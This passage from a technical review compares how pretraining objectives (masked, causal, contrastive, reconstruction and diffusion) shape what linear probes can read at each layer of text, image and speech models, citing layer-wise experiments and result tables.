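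Neither comparison included linear probes on frozen states, so neither shows which properties a probe could have read before fine-tuning, or at which layer. The Ettin pairs would suit such a test because Weller and colleagues released them with more than 200 checkpoints and the order of the training data.

### Causal training before masked training

Two studies from 2026 do use frozen states from models that combine the objectives. The idea of combining them comes from a further experiment by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, in which causal training followed by masked training beat masked training alone on the same total budget. *MoganBert-TR* (Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay, 2026) cites the average text classification scores at 610 million parameters: 87.00 for masked training alone, 83.58 for causal training alone, and 87.85 for causal training in the first quarter followed by masked training.

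Yılmaz and colleagues repeated the comparison in Turkish with two models of 149 million parameters each. One was trained with the masked objective for all 10,000 steps, and the other with the causal objective for about the first 2,500. The table gives scores on frozen states, in percent. The first four rows are linear probe scores, and the last is the share of searches that ranked the right passage first by comparing vectors directly.

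| Test | Masked only | Causal, then masked |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 87.62 | 87.42 |
| News category | 97.39 | 97.39 |
| Relation between two sentences | 48.53 | 50.22 |
| Product reviews (two classes) | 80.75 | 81.80 |
| Right passage found first | 2.96 | 10.86 |

The models have nearly the same linear probe results, but their search results differ by a factor of 3.7. A simple example shows how this can happen. The states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or 0.98, so a search would treat them as almost identical, but a linear probe can ignore the first number and separate them perfectly. In the masked-only model, a single direction accounted for 28.1% of the variance, compared with 11.9% in the other model. Yılmaz and colleagues attribute the masked-only model's poor search results to this direction.

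With only one run per model, the differences between the probe scores could easily be noise. The search gap is much larger, but it also needs to be replicated. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to treat nearest neighbours or clusters, including those in the 2019 study, as a substitute for linear probes.

Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, asked which layers a causal phase changes. They further trained pretrained French and English masked models on biomedical text. One version switched to causal training and then returned to masked training for a tenth as many tokens. The other used masked training throughout, on the same data. After fine-tuning, the causal detour raised the smaller French model's average F1 score from 58.9 to 61.6. Gains in English were smaller, at 0.3 to 0.8 points.

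To compare the two versions layer by layer, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two sets of hidden states have the same structure and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Two masked models with different random seeds also diverge, so the researchers calculated

ratio = (1 − CKA of detour and masked model) / (1 − CKA of two masked models)

A ratio of 1 means that the detour changed a layer no more than a new seed would. The ratio was between 5 and 44 in layers 0 to 7, and close to 1 in the deeper layers. After the return to masked training, the overall divergence soon levelled off and stayed almost constant for another 8 billion tokens, so the last objective didn't erase the effects of the one before it.

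The researchers also tested whether the improvement depends on the low layers. Freezing layers 0 to 7 during the causal phase lowered the average score from 61.6 to 59.3, which was not significantly different from the masked baseline's 58.9. Freezing layers 8 to 14 instead lowered it only to 61.2. All these scores come from fine-tuning the smaller French model.

Two further tests used frozen states. On a French dataset of clinical cases, linear probes scored 39.9 after the detour and 32.8 without it. This gain is probably larger than usual, because Touchent and de la Clergerie chose the dataset for its large gap. They also inserted a medical fact into a long document and probed a summary token to detect whether the fact was present. Accuracy was 62.2% after the detour and 51.6% without it, which is close to chance if the test was balanced.

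After training, the researchers copied layers from the detour model into the masked model. Copying the low layers lowered the probe score on the clinical cases slightly, from 32.8 to 31.9, while copying the middle layers raised it to 35.3, about a third of the way to the detour model's score. The low layers had to change during training, but the later layers had adapted to them, so copying the low layers alone didn't transfer the benefit. For the same reason, a probe can improve at a layer other than the one the objective changed most.

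Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the change to causal training's denser signal, since the model learns from every token. But the causal phase also prevents tokens from attending to later ones, and the experiment doesn't separate these two possible causes. Computing the causal loss on only 30% of tokens, the same share as in the masked baseline, would help separate them.

They also tried the reverse detour, switching the causal model Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) to masked training and back. Its final divergence was 26.3%, compared with 67.2% for a masked model of similar size after a causal detour. They suggest that returning to causal training erases more of the detour's effect because the model again learns from every token. The evidence is weak, as the two models differ in family and language. Changing only the random seed also produced a divergence of 49.7% in the smaller masked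 model, so the raw figures don't measure the lasting effect of a detour.

### Layer profiles of large causal models

Newer measurements of released models test the 2019 findings at a much larger scale, though without matched objectives. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify the current token at every layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models tuned to produce text embeddings. Each probe maps a hidden state to a new vector and compares that vector with the input vector of every token in the vocabulary.

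Accuracy was high in the first layers and fell to its lowest level around the middle, as the 2019 results would suggest. It then partly recovered before falling again near the output. The earlier study found no such recovery in its causal model. That model had only six layers and may have been too shallow to show one, or the clustering may have hidden it. Later layers may also have made the words easier for a probe to read without adding information.

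One of the embedding models, a version of Gemma 3 with two-way attention, has a similar dip in the middle, so the dip doesn't depend on causal attention at inference. But this model was originally pretrained as a causal model and may have inherited the dip from that training, since the detour experiments suggest that effects of the first objective can survive a later change.

Rizwan and colleagues tested whether layers capture meaning better where word identity is harder to read. They used groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. A layer passes if its vectors for the original and the paraphrase are the closest pair. When vectors were averaged over all tokens, performance often dipped around the middle layers, where linear probes also had the most trouble identifying the words. Shared words can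 thus dominate the distances between vectors even when the individual words are hard to read.

Scores on text classification, including those from linear probes, dipped similarly at about 40% to 60% of the model's depth. They usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. This conflicts with Skean and colleagues' argument that the compressed middle layers contain the strongest representations.

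Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, found an earlier peak. They fitted more than 54,000 linear probes to nine causal models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using 24 text classification tasks that covered 31 languages. The best depth was between 50% and 70% of the way through every model, and averaged 60%.

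That peak appears mostly in a vector computed inside the layer, not in the usual hidden state. Odonnat and colleagues probed each layer's output and seven intermediate results within the layer. Probes usually did best on the output of the second normalisation step, which rescales the token's vector between attention and the feed-forward calculation. At 60% depth, probes on this vector beat probes on the last hidden state by an average of 2.4 points. Probes on the ordinary hidden state at 60% depth beat that baseline by only about 0.5 points, and in the smallest Llama model they fell 1.1 points below it.

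The study doesn't establish why normalisation helps, but normalising may prevent tokens with very large vectors from dominating the average over the text. The choice of vector within a layer mattered more in this study than moving from the last layer to 60% depth.

The two studies used different tasks, which may explain their remaining disagreement about the middle layers. The choice of vector may also explain it. Both found that the last layer is often not the best one for classifying texts. Neither tested truth labels, so 60% is a sensible depth to include in a search for a truth probe, but these results don't justify choosing it without a search.

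## Comparisons in images and speech

Contrastive text models usually start from a network already trained with another objective, so there are few clean comparisons in text between contrastive learning and reconstruction. Image researchers have trained both kinds of model from scratch on the same photographs with the same architecture. Speech models are less closely matched, but they differ in whether the prediction target comes from the network's input or one of its deeper layers.

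Most of the image studies use ViT-B, a vision Transformer with 12 layers. It cuts a photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, treats each patch as a token and adds a summary token. MoCo v3 is a contrastive method that matches two distorted views of a photograph. SimMIM and MAE hide patches and predict their pixels. SimMIM predicts them with a shallow output head, while MAE passes the encoder's states to a separate Transformer decoder. Researchers discard the decoder after pretraining and probe the encoder.

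### Low probe scores and high fine-tuned scores

In *Objectives Matter*, Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on the last layer's summary token in three ViT-B models pretrained on ImageNet. In *Denoising Autoregressive Representation Learning*, Li, Bornschein and Chen (2024) list published results for the same methods after fine-tuning, including some for the larger ViT-L. The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet's object classes.

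| Method | Objective | Linear probe, ViT-B | Fine-tuned, ViT-B | Fine-tuned, ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | Contrastive | 76.3 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| DINO | Non-contrastive joint embedding | 77.8 | 82.8 | not listed |
| MAE | Masked reconstruction | 67.7 | 83.6 | 85.9 |

MAE trails MoCo v3 by 8.6 points under a linear probe. After fine-tuning, it leads by 0.4 points, and by 1.8 points in the larger network. In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) report the same reversal between MoCo v3 and SimMIM. But in networks smaller than ViT-B, MoCo v3, the contrastive model, stayed ahead after fine-tuning.

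Fine-tuning changes every weight in the network using more than a million labelled photographs, so much of the final score can come from the labels. Li and colleagues trained a ViT-L on the labelled photographs without pretraining and reached 82.7%. MAE pretraining adds about three points to that, although the training recipes differ. The fine-tuned score indicates how good a starting point the pretrained network is.

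Shekhar and colleagues tested whether MAE's last layer contains the classes in a form that a linear probe can't read, and whether earlier layers contain them instead. A non-linear probe with three layers raised MAE's accuracy by 1.3 points. A linear probe on the summary tokens of the last layer and the best intermediate layer together reached 69.5%, and one on all the layers reached 70.1%. Giving the probe a second copy of the last layer did not produce this gain, so the extra inputs alone don't explain it. For MoCo v3 and DINO, a deeper probe or an extra layer added less than half a point, and using all the layers lowered the score slightly.

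Some class information in MAE is therefore non-linear or spread over several layers, but even the best of these probes scored six points below MoCo v3. The choice of token may explain part of the remaining gap. MoCo v3 and DINO compute their losses from the summary token, while MAE's pixel loss does little to make the network collect class information there. When Shekhar and colleagues averaged the patch tokens and classified images by their nearest neighbours, the models' last layers differed less.

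After fine-tuning, a probe on the MAE did no better with intermediate layers added than with the last layer alone. The fine-tuned MAE also closely resembled the pretrained MoCo v3 by centred kernel alignment, the similarity measure from the causal-detour experiments. The attention layers had differed most between the two models before fine-tuning, and were among the most similar afterwards. Shekhar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganises class information into the last layer. Their results fit that account, but don't show whether the information moved there or the network learned it from the labels.

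Another experiment used an image generator that received only the last layer's summary token, so whatever varies between the generated images is missing from that token. The generated objects faced either way when the token came from MoCo v3 or DINO, but always faced the same way as in the source photograph when it came from MAE. Fine-tuning MAE removed this information. Joint-embedding training often mirrors one of the two views, which rewards the network for ignoring left and right. A probe for the direction an animal faces would probably do better on MAE, although Shekhar and colleagues didn't train one.

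MAE also did better than MoCo v3 at locating objects. Shekhar and colleagues kept the networks frozen and trained a detector on their states, which is much more powerful than a linear probe. MAE had an average precision of 30.3, against 28.8 for MoCo v3. The lead came from small objects (18.7 against 15.5), while MoCo v3 was slightly better on large ones. DINO beat both in its standard form, which trains on crops of very different sizes. Without those crops it scored 30.0, just below MAE, so changing the augmentation reversed the order of DINO and MAE.

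### Shape, texture and the last layers

Park and colleagues trace the difference between MoCo v3 and SimMIM to attention. In the late layers of MoCo v3, attention reaches across the whole photograph and often follows the outline of the object. It also becomes nearly the same for every patch. They measured this with the normalised mutual information between the patch that receives information, q, and the patch that supplies it, k:

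I(q, k) / √(H(q) H(k))

Here I is the mutual information and H is the entropy. The result is 0 if all patches attend to the same tokens in the same proportions. In the late layers, this value was much lower for MoCo v3 than for SimMIM, whose patches mostly attend to their own surroundings.

When all patches attend to the same sources, attention adds nearly the same vector to each. Suppose two patches of a photograph have the states (1, 0) and (3, 0), and attention adds (0, 5) to both. They stay 2 apart, but their average moves from (2, 0) to (2, 5). If attention adds (0, −5) to the patches of another photograph, a flat boundary can now separate the two photographs, although the patches within each are no easier to tell apart. SimMIM's attention moves each patch differently, which preserves local detail but separates whole images less.

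Park and colleagues tested this explanation by restricting attention in MoCo v3 to nearby patches. Narrowing the range of attention lowered the linear probe's accuracy and raised the fine-tuned accuracy. The contrastive objective stayed the same, so the range of attention seems to account for at least part of the reversal.

They also trained linear probes for object classes and tested them on photographs with altered textures. The probes on MoCo v3 relied more on shape than those on SimMIM, and even more than those on a network trained with class labels. Noise in the fine detail of the images hurt SimMIM more than MoCo v3. Both differences shrank after fine-tuning but did not disappear. These results fit the earlier linear analysis, in which joint embedding drops whatever the augmentation disturbs, since blurring and recolouring disturb texture more than outline.

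The two models also differed in where the classes were most readable. SimMIM had the higher probe accuracy in the early layers, but its accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer and then declined, while MoCo v3 kept improving with depth and overtook it. Park and colleagues argue that SimMIM's last layers act as a decoder, reconstructing the image from features built in earlier layers, because its output head is too shallow to turn abstract features back into pixels.

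MAE can be used to test this explanation because it has a separate decoder. SimMIM's last four layers reduced the fine detail in the hidden states. MAE's late encoder layers mostly did not, and its decoder carried more of the coarse structure instead. A separate decoder therefore seems to take over some of the reconstruction from the encoder. MAE still had a low probe score in Shekhar and colleagues' tests, so the decoder doesn't remove the whole disadvantage. Even SimMIM's best layer scored below MoCo v3's best layer, so choosing a better layer would narrow the gap between the objectives but not close it.

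A network can also be trained on both objectives at once. Park and colleagues trained a model on a weighted sum of the two losses, with 20% of the weight on the contrastive loss. Its early layers behaved like SimMIM's and its late layers like MoCo v3's. On ImageNet, combined training outperformed training on either objective alone, under both linear probing and fine-tuning. The table gives the results on two other datasets.

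| Training loss | Species classification, accuracy (%) | Scene segmentation, overlap with the true regions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimMIM only | 62.1 | 35.4 |
| 80% SimMIM, 20% MoCo v3 | 68.8 | 42.2 |
| MoCo v3 only | 66.2 | 39.7 |

In the last column, MoCo v3 beats SimMIM, which conflicts with Park and colleagues' broader claim that contrastive models are poorly suited to tasks that label each part of an image. The training was fairly short, and masked models may need more of it to show their advantage.

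### Predicting the next patch

Li and colleagues built an image model that is closer to a causal language model. It reads the patches row by row and predicts each one from those before it. In the denoising version, a small decoder receives the Transformer's output and a noisy copy of the next patch, and has to recover the clean patch x. The noisy copy is

√γ x + √(1 − γ) ε

where ε is random noise and γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 the decoder receives the clean patch, and at γ = 0 it receives only noise.

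Linear probe accuracy for object classes rose until roughly the middle of the network and then fell. The peak came later in ViT-B than in larger models, perhaps because encoding the image takes up a greater share of a small network's layers. Probe scores were generally lower than those of contrastive models. After fine-tuning, the denoising version reached 81.9% in ViT-B and 84.9% in ViT-L, so this model too had weak probe results but strong fine-tuned ones.

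The mid-network peak can't be credited to denoising alone, because the paper's comparisons use a noise distribution with an average γ of about 0.03, which leaves almost nothing of the patch in the noisy copy. The model then has to rely on the earlier patches, as in ordinary next-patch prediction. Fine-tuned accuracy dropped quickly when more of the training patches were only lightly corrupted. Li and colleagues conclude that the model learns mainly from next-patch prediction, and that the noise levels best for learning object classes differ from those best for generating images. With much larger patches, a more even mix of noise levels worked better. A denoising objective can therefore favour different features depending on its noise levels, even if the loss has the same form.

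### Does the contrast between shape and texture survive?

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) covers 25 vision Transformers, many newer than those in the 2023 studies. Its linear probes classify each image patch as part of the main object or the background. The researchers trained the probes on ordinary photographs, then tested them without retraining on the same scenes with random textures or colours in each region. If a model separates object from background by texture, its probe should fail on these images.

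Another test used artificial shapes surrounded by background, with sizes and positions chosen to make simple shortcuts unreliable. The table gives percent accuracy for the most comparable models and two baselines. One baseline uses only a patch's location in the image, and the other uses the regions' true outlines to pick the object by area.

| Model or baseline | Photographs | Replaced textures | Surrounded shapes |
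|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-B | 97.9 | 95.9 | 95.0 |
| DINO, ViT-B | 97.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |
| MAE, ViT-L | 98.1 | 94.7 | 93.1 |
| Location only | 79.8 | 79.8 | 72.1 |
| Area only | 92.4 | 94.4 | 66.0 |

MAE does at least as well as DINO when the textures change, contrary to what a simple division into shape-based and texture-based objectives would predict. The middle column is weak evidence on its own, since picking a region by its area gives 94.4%. The surrounded shapes are more convincing because both baselines do badly there. The two ViT-B models score almost the same on these shapes. Across all 25 models, the masked group and the DINO group did not differ significantly in any of the tests.

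The group averages are hard to interpret because several of the masked models were later trained on class labels, and one was trained to predict a contrastive model's features instead of pixels. The study also left out MoCo v3 and SimMIM. Its results still rule out the general claim that probes can't read shape from masked models. Park and colleagues' narrower finding, that probes for object classes rely on texture in SimMIM, could still hold. Information about whether a hidden patch lies inside an object makes the patch easier to reconstruct, so masked training may well make outlines readable at each patch without combining them into a description of the whole image.

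For most of the models, object and background were easiest to separate in the middle layers, whatever the pretraining objective. The task involves a single patch and its surroundings, so the best layer for it may not be the best layer for naming the object.

### Phones and words in speech models

In speech models, convolutional layers convert a recording into short frames of local features, often 20 milliseconds apart, and 12 or 24 Transformer layers then add context. Researchers often test these models for phones, individual speech sounds such as the vowel in "cat".

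wav2vec 2.0 hides stretches of the recording and has to pick out the correct local features for each stretch from a set of distractors. Its loss is contrastive, but the target comes from just above the input. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-Wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, found that its hidden states first move away from the local features and then, in later layers, become more similar to them again. This resembles the late recovery of word identity in masked text models, although the last two layers often broke the trend.

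In the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0, information about phones peaked around layers 6 and 7. In the 24-layer model with the most training data, layers 12 to 18 contained the most information about word identity, and layers 14 to 16 the most about word meaning. Phone information was highest at layer 11 and at layers 18 and 19, and dipped between them. Before the model was tuned for speech recognition, its last few layers became more like the input again. Tuning stopped this and increased the information about word identity in those layers.

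HuBERT also predicts masked stretches of audio, but its targets are cluster labels, which its developers create by grouping the hidden states from an intermediate layer of an earlier HuBERT model. *Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) compares 11 models, including wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and several of their descendants. It uses canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in the hidden states that correlate most strongly with a given set of labels. This method resembles a linear probe more than the clustering in the 2019 text experiments does, because it depends on linear relationships.

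| Model | Source of the target | Loss | Where phone information peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | Local features | Contrastive | Intermediate layers, with a drop at the top |
| HuBERT, first round | Clusters of simple acoustic features | Classification | Lower than in the later round |
| HuBERT, later round | Clusters of an intermediate layer's states | Classification | Higher layers |

Both rounds of HuBERT training use the same kind of loss, but phone information peaks at different layers, so Pasad and colleagues suspect that the source of the target matters more than the form of the loss. To predict acoustic detail, the last layers must encode it again. Clusters from an intermediate layer already correspond more closely to phones, so the last layers can predict them without discarding phone information. However, the evidence for the first round comes from HuBERT's developers, who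 used clustering, and the 11 models also differ in training data. Hidden states changed little from layer to layer in an untrained network, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the profiles.

A layer's correlation with word labels was also a good guide to how useful the layer would be. The rank correlation between this measure and the layer's performance averaged 0.90 over ten combinations of model and task, with tasks such as speech recognition and identifying a speaker's intent. There were exceptions, such as two late layers of the large wav2vec 2.0. Speech recognition models trained on them failed to converge, even though the layers had a fairly high correlation with phones. The best layer was never one of the top two in the network.

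### Changing only the target

He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of the target more directly in *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations*. They used S-JEPA, a recent speech model whose target for each frame is a probability distribution over 100 acoustic clusters. They altered the target by keeping the most likely cluster and its probability but moving the other probabilities, unchanged, to randomly chosen clusters. For example, if a frame's original target gives 0.6 to cluster 3, 0.3 to cluster 7 and 0.1 to cluster 20, the altered target might give 0.6 to cluster 3, 0.3 to cluster 51 and 0.1 to cluster 88.

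He and colleagues trained three pairs of models. Both models in a pair had the same starting weights, data order and masks, but one was trained on the original targets and the other on altered targets. Linear probes identified phones more accurately in the models trained on the original targets, by 1.55, 0.12 and 1.07 percentage points. Probes for changes in the sound spectrum also did better in those models. The researchers then continued training the first pair without the alteration, letting each model generate its own targets. After another 100,000 steps, the phone gap was 1.77 points, while most of the gap for the sound spectrum had disappeared.

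This comparison is much cleaner than one between released models, but the effect on phones is small and the models trained on only 20 hours of speech. The experiment shows that secondary detail in the target can affect what a probe reads. However, the alteration also makes part of the target unpredictable, because each frame gets its own random reassignment. Comparing two equally predictable targets would be closer to a choice between pretraining objectives.

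### Who is speaking

Speaker identity is a useful contrast to phones because it stays constant throughout an utterance. In *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?*, Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues (2024) compared masked-prediction models with a version of DINO that learns to match different segments of the same utterance. These segments share a speaker but usually contain different words. The researchers froze each model and trained small models on a weighted sum of its layers.

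| Model | Parameters | Speaker identification, accuracy (%) | Phone recognition, error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT Base | 94 million | 66.6 | 5.7 |
| WavLM Large, a descendant of HuBERT | 315 million | 92.9 | 4.3 |
| DINO on utterances | 15 million | 97.6 | 33.8 |
| Speaker labels (supervised) | 15 million | 98.5 | 34.1 |

The DINO model identifies speakers best among the models trained without labels, but makes about six to eight times as many phone errors as the masked models. Joint-embedding theory predicts this, since the matching segments share a voice but not the words. The comparison is poorly controlled, because the DINO model also has far fewer parameters than the masked models and a different architecture and training data. The supervised model has the same architecture and data as the DINO model and almost the same phone error rate, so either the architecture and data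 or the focus on speakers could explain why both make more phone errors than the masked models.

Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, trained linear probes to identify 40 speakers from single frames. In the late layers of wav2vec 2.0 and of data2vec, which learns to predict a network's own hidden states for masked speech, the probes were less accurate than they were on untrained networks. In the untrained networks, speaker accuracy rose with depth, possibly because random attention averages the sound over more of the utterance, which makes the speaker easier to identify.

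Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) complicate this finding in *Beyond Decodability*. They also probed single frames, and compared the pretrained wav2vec 2.0 with a version tuned for speech recognition. Towards the last layers, speaker identity became easier to read in the pretrained model, after a dip in the middle layers, but harder to read in the tuned one. Mohamed and colleagues call their wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec checkpoints "base-960h", which is also the name of public versions tuned for speech recognition. If they used those versions, the low speaker scores may reflect the tuning and not the pretraining objective.

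The checkpoint names are inconclusive, but Mohamed and colleagues found phones most readable in the late middle layers of wav2vec 2.0, which looks more like the pretrained model. The two studies also used different recordings and may have split them differently. Mohamed and colleagues used separate utterances for training and testing, while Shen and colleagues describe only a random split that balances the speakers. If frames from one utterance were in both the training and test sets, their probes could have recognised the recording instead of the voice. Running both sets of probes on the same checkpoints would resolve the disagreement.

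Shen and colleagues also reversed the usual direction of probing with an encoding probe, which predicts the hidden state from known properties of the speech, such as its acoustics, phones and speaker. They then remove one property and measure how much less of the hidden state's variance the probe explains. At the best layers of the pretrained wav2vec 2.0, ordinary linear probes were 94.5% accurate on speakers and 70.3% on phones. But removing the speaker from the encoding probe made less difference than removing the phones or the acoustics. Speaker identity accounted for most of the variance in the last layers only in a version tuned to identify speakers.

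A property can therefore be easy to read while occupying a small part of the hidden state. One weakness of the encoding probe is that a property's measured contribution depends on how many numbers describe the property and how well they describe it. Adding an encoding probe is useful when two objectives give similar probe scores, because it can show whether a property dominates one model's hidden states and barely affects the other's.

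### What may carry over to text

In both fields, the last layers adapt to the training target. The last layers of SimMIM return to representing pixels and those of wav2vec 2.0 to acoustic features, so object classes and phones are easier to read from earlier layers. MoCo v3 and the later HuBERT don't show the same decline because their targets already depend on the objects or phones being probed. The same reasoning should apply to language models. Most of them resemble SimMIM more than MAE, since they turn the last hidden state into token scores with little or no separate decoder. Their last layers therefore have to do the decoding, which is a good reason to search earlier layers for properties that predicting the next token doesn't directly require.

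The type of loss does not reliably predict where in a network a property will be readable. wav2vec 2.0 is contrastive, but its layers behave like those of a reconstruction model. Shekhar and colleagues found the reverse in an image model that receives masked photographs but learns by matching views. Its hidden states and predictions were closer to those of MoCo v3 and DINO than to those of MAE. Comparisons of text models should therefore describe what the network predicts and from what input, as well as the type of loss.

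The size of the gap between contrastive and reconstruction models is less likely to carry over to text. Cropping and recolouring a photograph usually leave its object class unchanged, so contrastive training with these augmentations favours the property that most image probes test. Text has no equally convenient augmentation for truth. A paraphrase keeps a statement's truth value, but it also keeps the topic and nearly all the rest of the meaning, so training a model to match paraphrases doesn't particularly favour separating true statements from false ones.

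Text tokens also leave out most of the fine detail that a model must capture to reconstruct images or audio. Probing for speaker identity is a poor guide to probing for truth, because almost any stretch of a recording contains evidence of the voice, while a single "not" can reverse the truth of a sentence. Averaging over many tokens may therefore help a speaker probe but hurt a truth probe on the same kind of network.

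## Diffusion language models compared with autoregressive ones

An autoregressive language model gives each token of a text one hidden state per layer. A diffusion language model can give it many, because the state also depends on which tokens are masked in the input. A researcher who probes such a model therefore has to choose a noise level, which in most of these models is the share of masked tokens, and decide whether to read the states of masked tokens, visible tokens or both.

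### Noise level and token choice

Noise can remove the property that a probe is meant to detect. Suppose the probe should separate "The capital of France is Paris" from "The capital of France is Rome". If a mask covers the last word, the two inputs are identical, and so are all their hidden states. If the truth of each statement depends on one token and the masking rate is t, the highest possible accuracy on a balanced test is

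(1 − t) + t/2 = 1 − t/2

At a masking rate of 0.5, the limit is 75%. It falls to 56% if the probe needs three tokens to be visible at once.

Probing complete text avoids this problem but creates another. LLaDA's training loss is computed only on masked tokens. A visible token's state at the last layer doesn't affect that loss, so pretraining doesn't directly make the state useful. Earlier layers are safer to probe because the predictions for masked tokens depend on visible tokens' states there.

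The right position to probe also depends on the model. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) started from the weights of the causal model Qwen2.5-7B and trained them further by diffusion, but the state at each position still predicts the next token. For the input "Thank you for ___ me", LLaDA predicts the missing word from the state at the blank, while Dream predicts it from the state at "for". A fair comparison of the two models should match states by the token they predict.

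The difference between hidden and visible tokens can be large. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) applied the output layer of MDLM, a 124-million-parameter diffusion model, to its intermediate states and measured how often the result matched the final text. For visible tokens, it matched more than 80% of the time from layer 5 onwards. For hidden tokens at layer 11, the match rate rose from 3.6% at the first denoising step to 53.1% at the last. A probe on the average of all token states mixes the two kinds in proportions that change with the noise level.

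MDLM also takes the noise level as an input and uses it to adjust its normalisation layers. When Zhou and colleagues included this adjustment in the output step, the match rose from about 8% to 87%. They conclude that the hidden states are essentially unreadable unless the noise level is known. That conclusion is too strong for linear probes, which learn their own weights, and Zhou and colleagues' probes read sentiment from the same model at a fixed masking rate. The result is still a good reason to test a probe at every noise level where it will be used.

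The best noise level can depend on the property. In MDLM, about three-quarters of the features that distinguished sports from business news did so less well as noise increased, while features for sentiment were about as likely to improve as to get worse. These features came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many components, only a few of which are active at once. The best noise level can also depend on the task when using a model's predictions. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used LLaDA to reconstruct translations and found that masking rates that were better for ranking the translations by quality were worse for locating errors in them.

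### Early layers in LLaDA, Qwen2.5 and Dream

Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, measured how much each layer changes a token's hidden state by calculating the cosine similarity between the states after neighbouring layers. In LLaDA, which was trained as a diffusion model from the start, the similarity stayed above 0.95 from layer 1 to layer 13. The last eight of its 32 layers changed the states most.

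Qwen2.5 has no such plateau, and its similarity already drops in places between layers 2 and 6. Dream's profile closely follows Qwen's, despite its diffusion training. The models split the same way on neighbouring tokens, whose states are very similar in LLaDA's first 16 layers but differ substantially at every depth in Qwen and Dream.

Goel and colleagues then skipped the layers that changed the states least, never two in a row, and tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and two of programming problems. The table shows the average percentage of its original score that each model kept.

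| Layers skipped | LLaDA, tuned | Qwen2.5, tuned | Dream, tuned | Dream, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102 | 85 | 85 | 78 |
| 4 | 93 | 43 | 29 | 65 |
| 6 | 92 | 5 | 4 | 17 |

LLaDA loses little performance when it skips six layers, or 18.75% of its depth, while the other models almost stop working. Goel and colleagues argue that Dream's base version declines more gradually than Qwen because diffusion training partly reorganised it. But they tested only the tuned version of Qwen, and the tuned version of Dream did no better than Qwen when four or six layers were skipped. The base version's advantage may therefore have more to do with tuning than with diffusion.

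These numbers don't measure how well a probe would perform. A layer may change a state's direction only slightly and still reverse a probe's output if the probe reads a small component of the state. Skipping a layer tests whether the model can still solve problems without it, not whether a probe can read a property there. Goel and colleagues note that cosine similarity doesn't measure how much information a state contains.

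The comparison also leaves the role of the objective uncertain. LLaDA differs from Qwen in architecture and training data as well as objective, while Dream uses Qwen's architecture and started from Qwen's weights. Dream's profile could therefore come from the architecture, the weights it inherited, or both. Training a model with Qwen's architecture from scratch by diffusion would help separate these explanations.

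Still, the earlier training plausibly has a lasting effect. Dream's diffusion training covered 580 billion tokens, about 3% of the 18 trillion used for Qwen2.5. In the smaller experiments with causal detours, the effects of one objective also survived later training on another. Dream's loss does not explicitly preserve Qwen's hidden states, but *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) keeps a frozen copy of the causal model during conversion and trains the diffusion model to match its hidden states layer by layer. Probes on models converted this way may resemble probes on the original causal model even more closely, which would make them poor evidence about the effects of the diffusion objective.

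### Sentiment at each layer

Zhou and colleagues trained linear probes on four diffusion models to separate positive from negative film reviews. They masked half of the tokens and averaged the hidden states over each review. The most useful comparison is between MDLM and SEDD, which share a 12-layer architecture and training data but differ in their loss. MDLM learns to predict the masked tokens, while SEDD learns ratios between the probabilities of different texts, using a loss called score entropy. The table gives probe accuracy in percent, with layers counted from 0.

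| Model | Parameters | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Best layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 124 million | 80.9 | 82.2 | 84.7 | 84.7 (layer 8) | 84.4 |
| SEDD | 124 million | 81.5 | 77.8 | 82.1 | 83.2 (layer 11) | 83.2 |
| Dream | 7 billion | 88.5 | 90.7 | 95.0 | 98.2 (layer 17) | 98.0 |
| LLaDA | 8 billion | 86.4 | 88.1 | 91.4 | 98.1 (layer 23) | 97.9 |

In MDLM, probe accuracy rises until layer 8 and then levels off, while in SEDD it falls by 3.7 points in the first layers and recovers later. The two models' best scores differ by only 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 points at layer 4. As with the five versions of BERT, the training task affects individual layers more than the best score. There is only one trained model per loss, so another random seed could change the curves. SEDD's early drop is large for a test with 2,000 reviews, but differences of about a point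 could easily be noise.

The two losses also led to different results when Zhou and colleagues tried to change the sentiment of generated text. In MDLM, steering worked best at layers 5 to 7, before the probe's peak. In SEDD, steering worked much better at layers 8 to 10, which were also good for probing, than at layers 5 to 7.

Probes on Dream and LLaDA reach almost the same accuracy. Accuracy peaks a little over 60% of the way through Dream and almost three-quarters of the way through LLaDA, but both curves are so flat near their peaks that the exact locations mean little. Probes for the topic of news articles peak later, at layer 23 in Dream and layer 28 in LLaDA.

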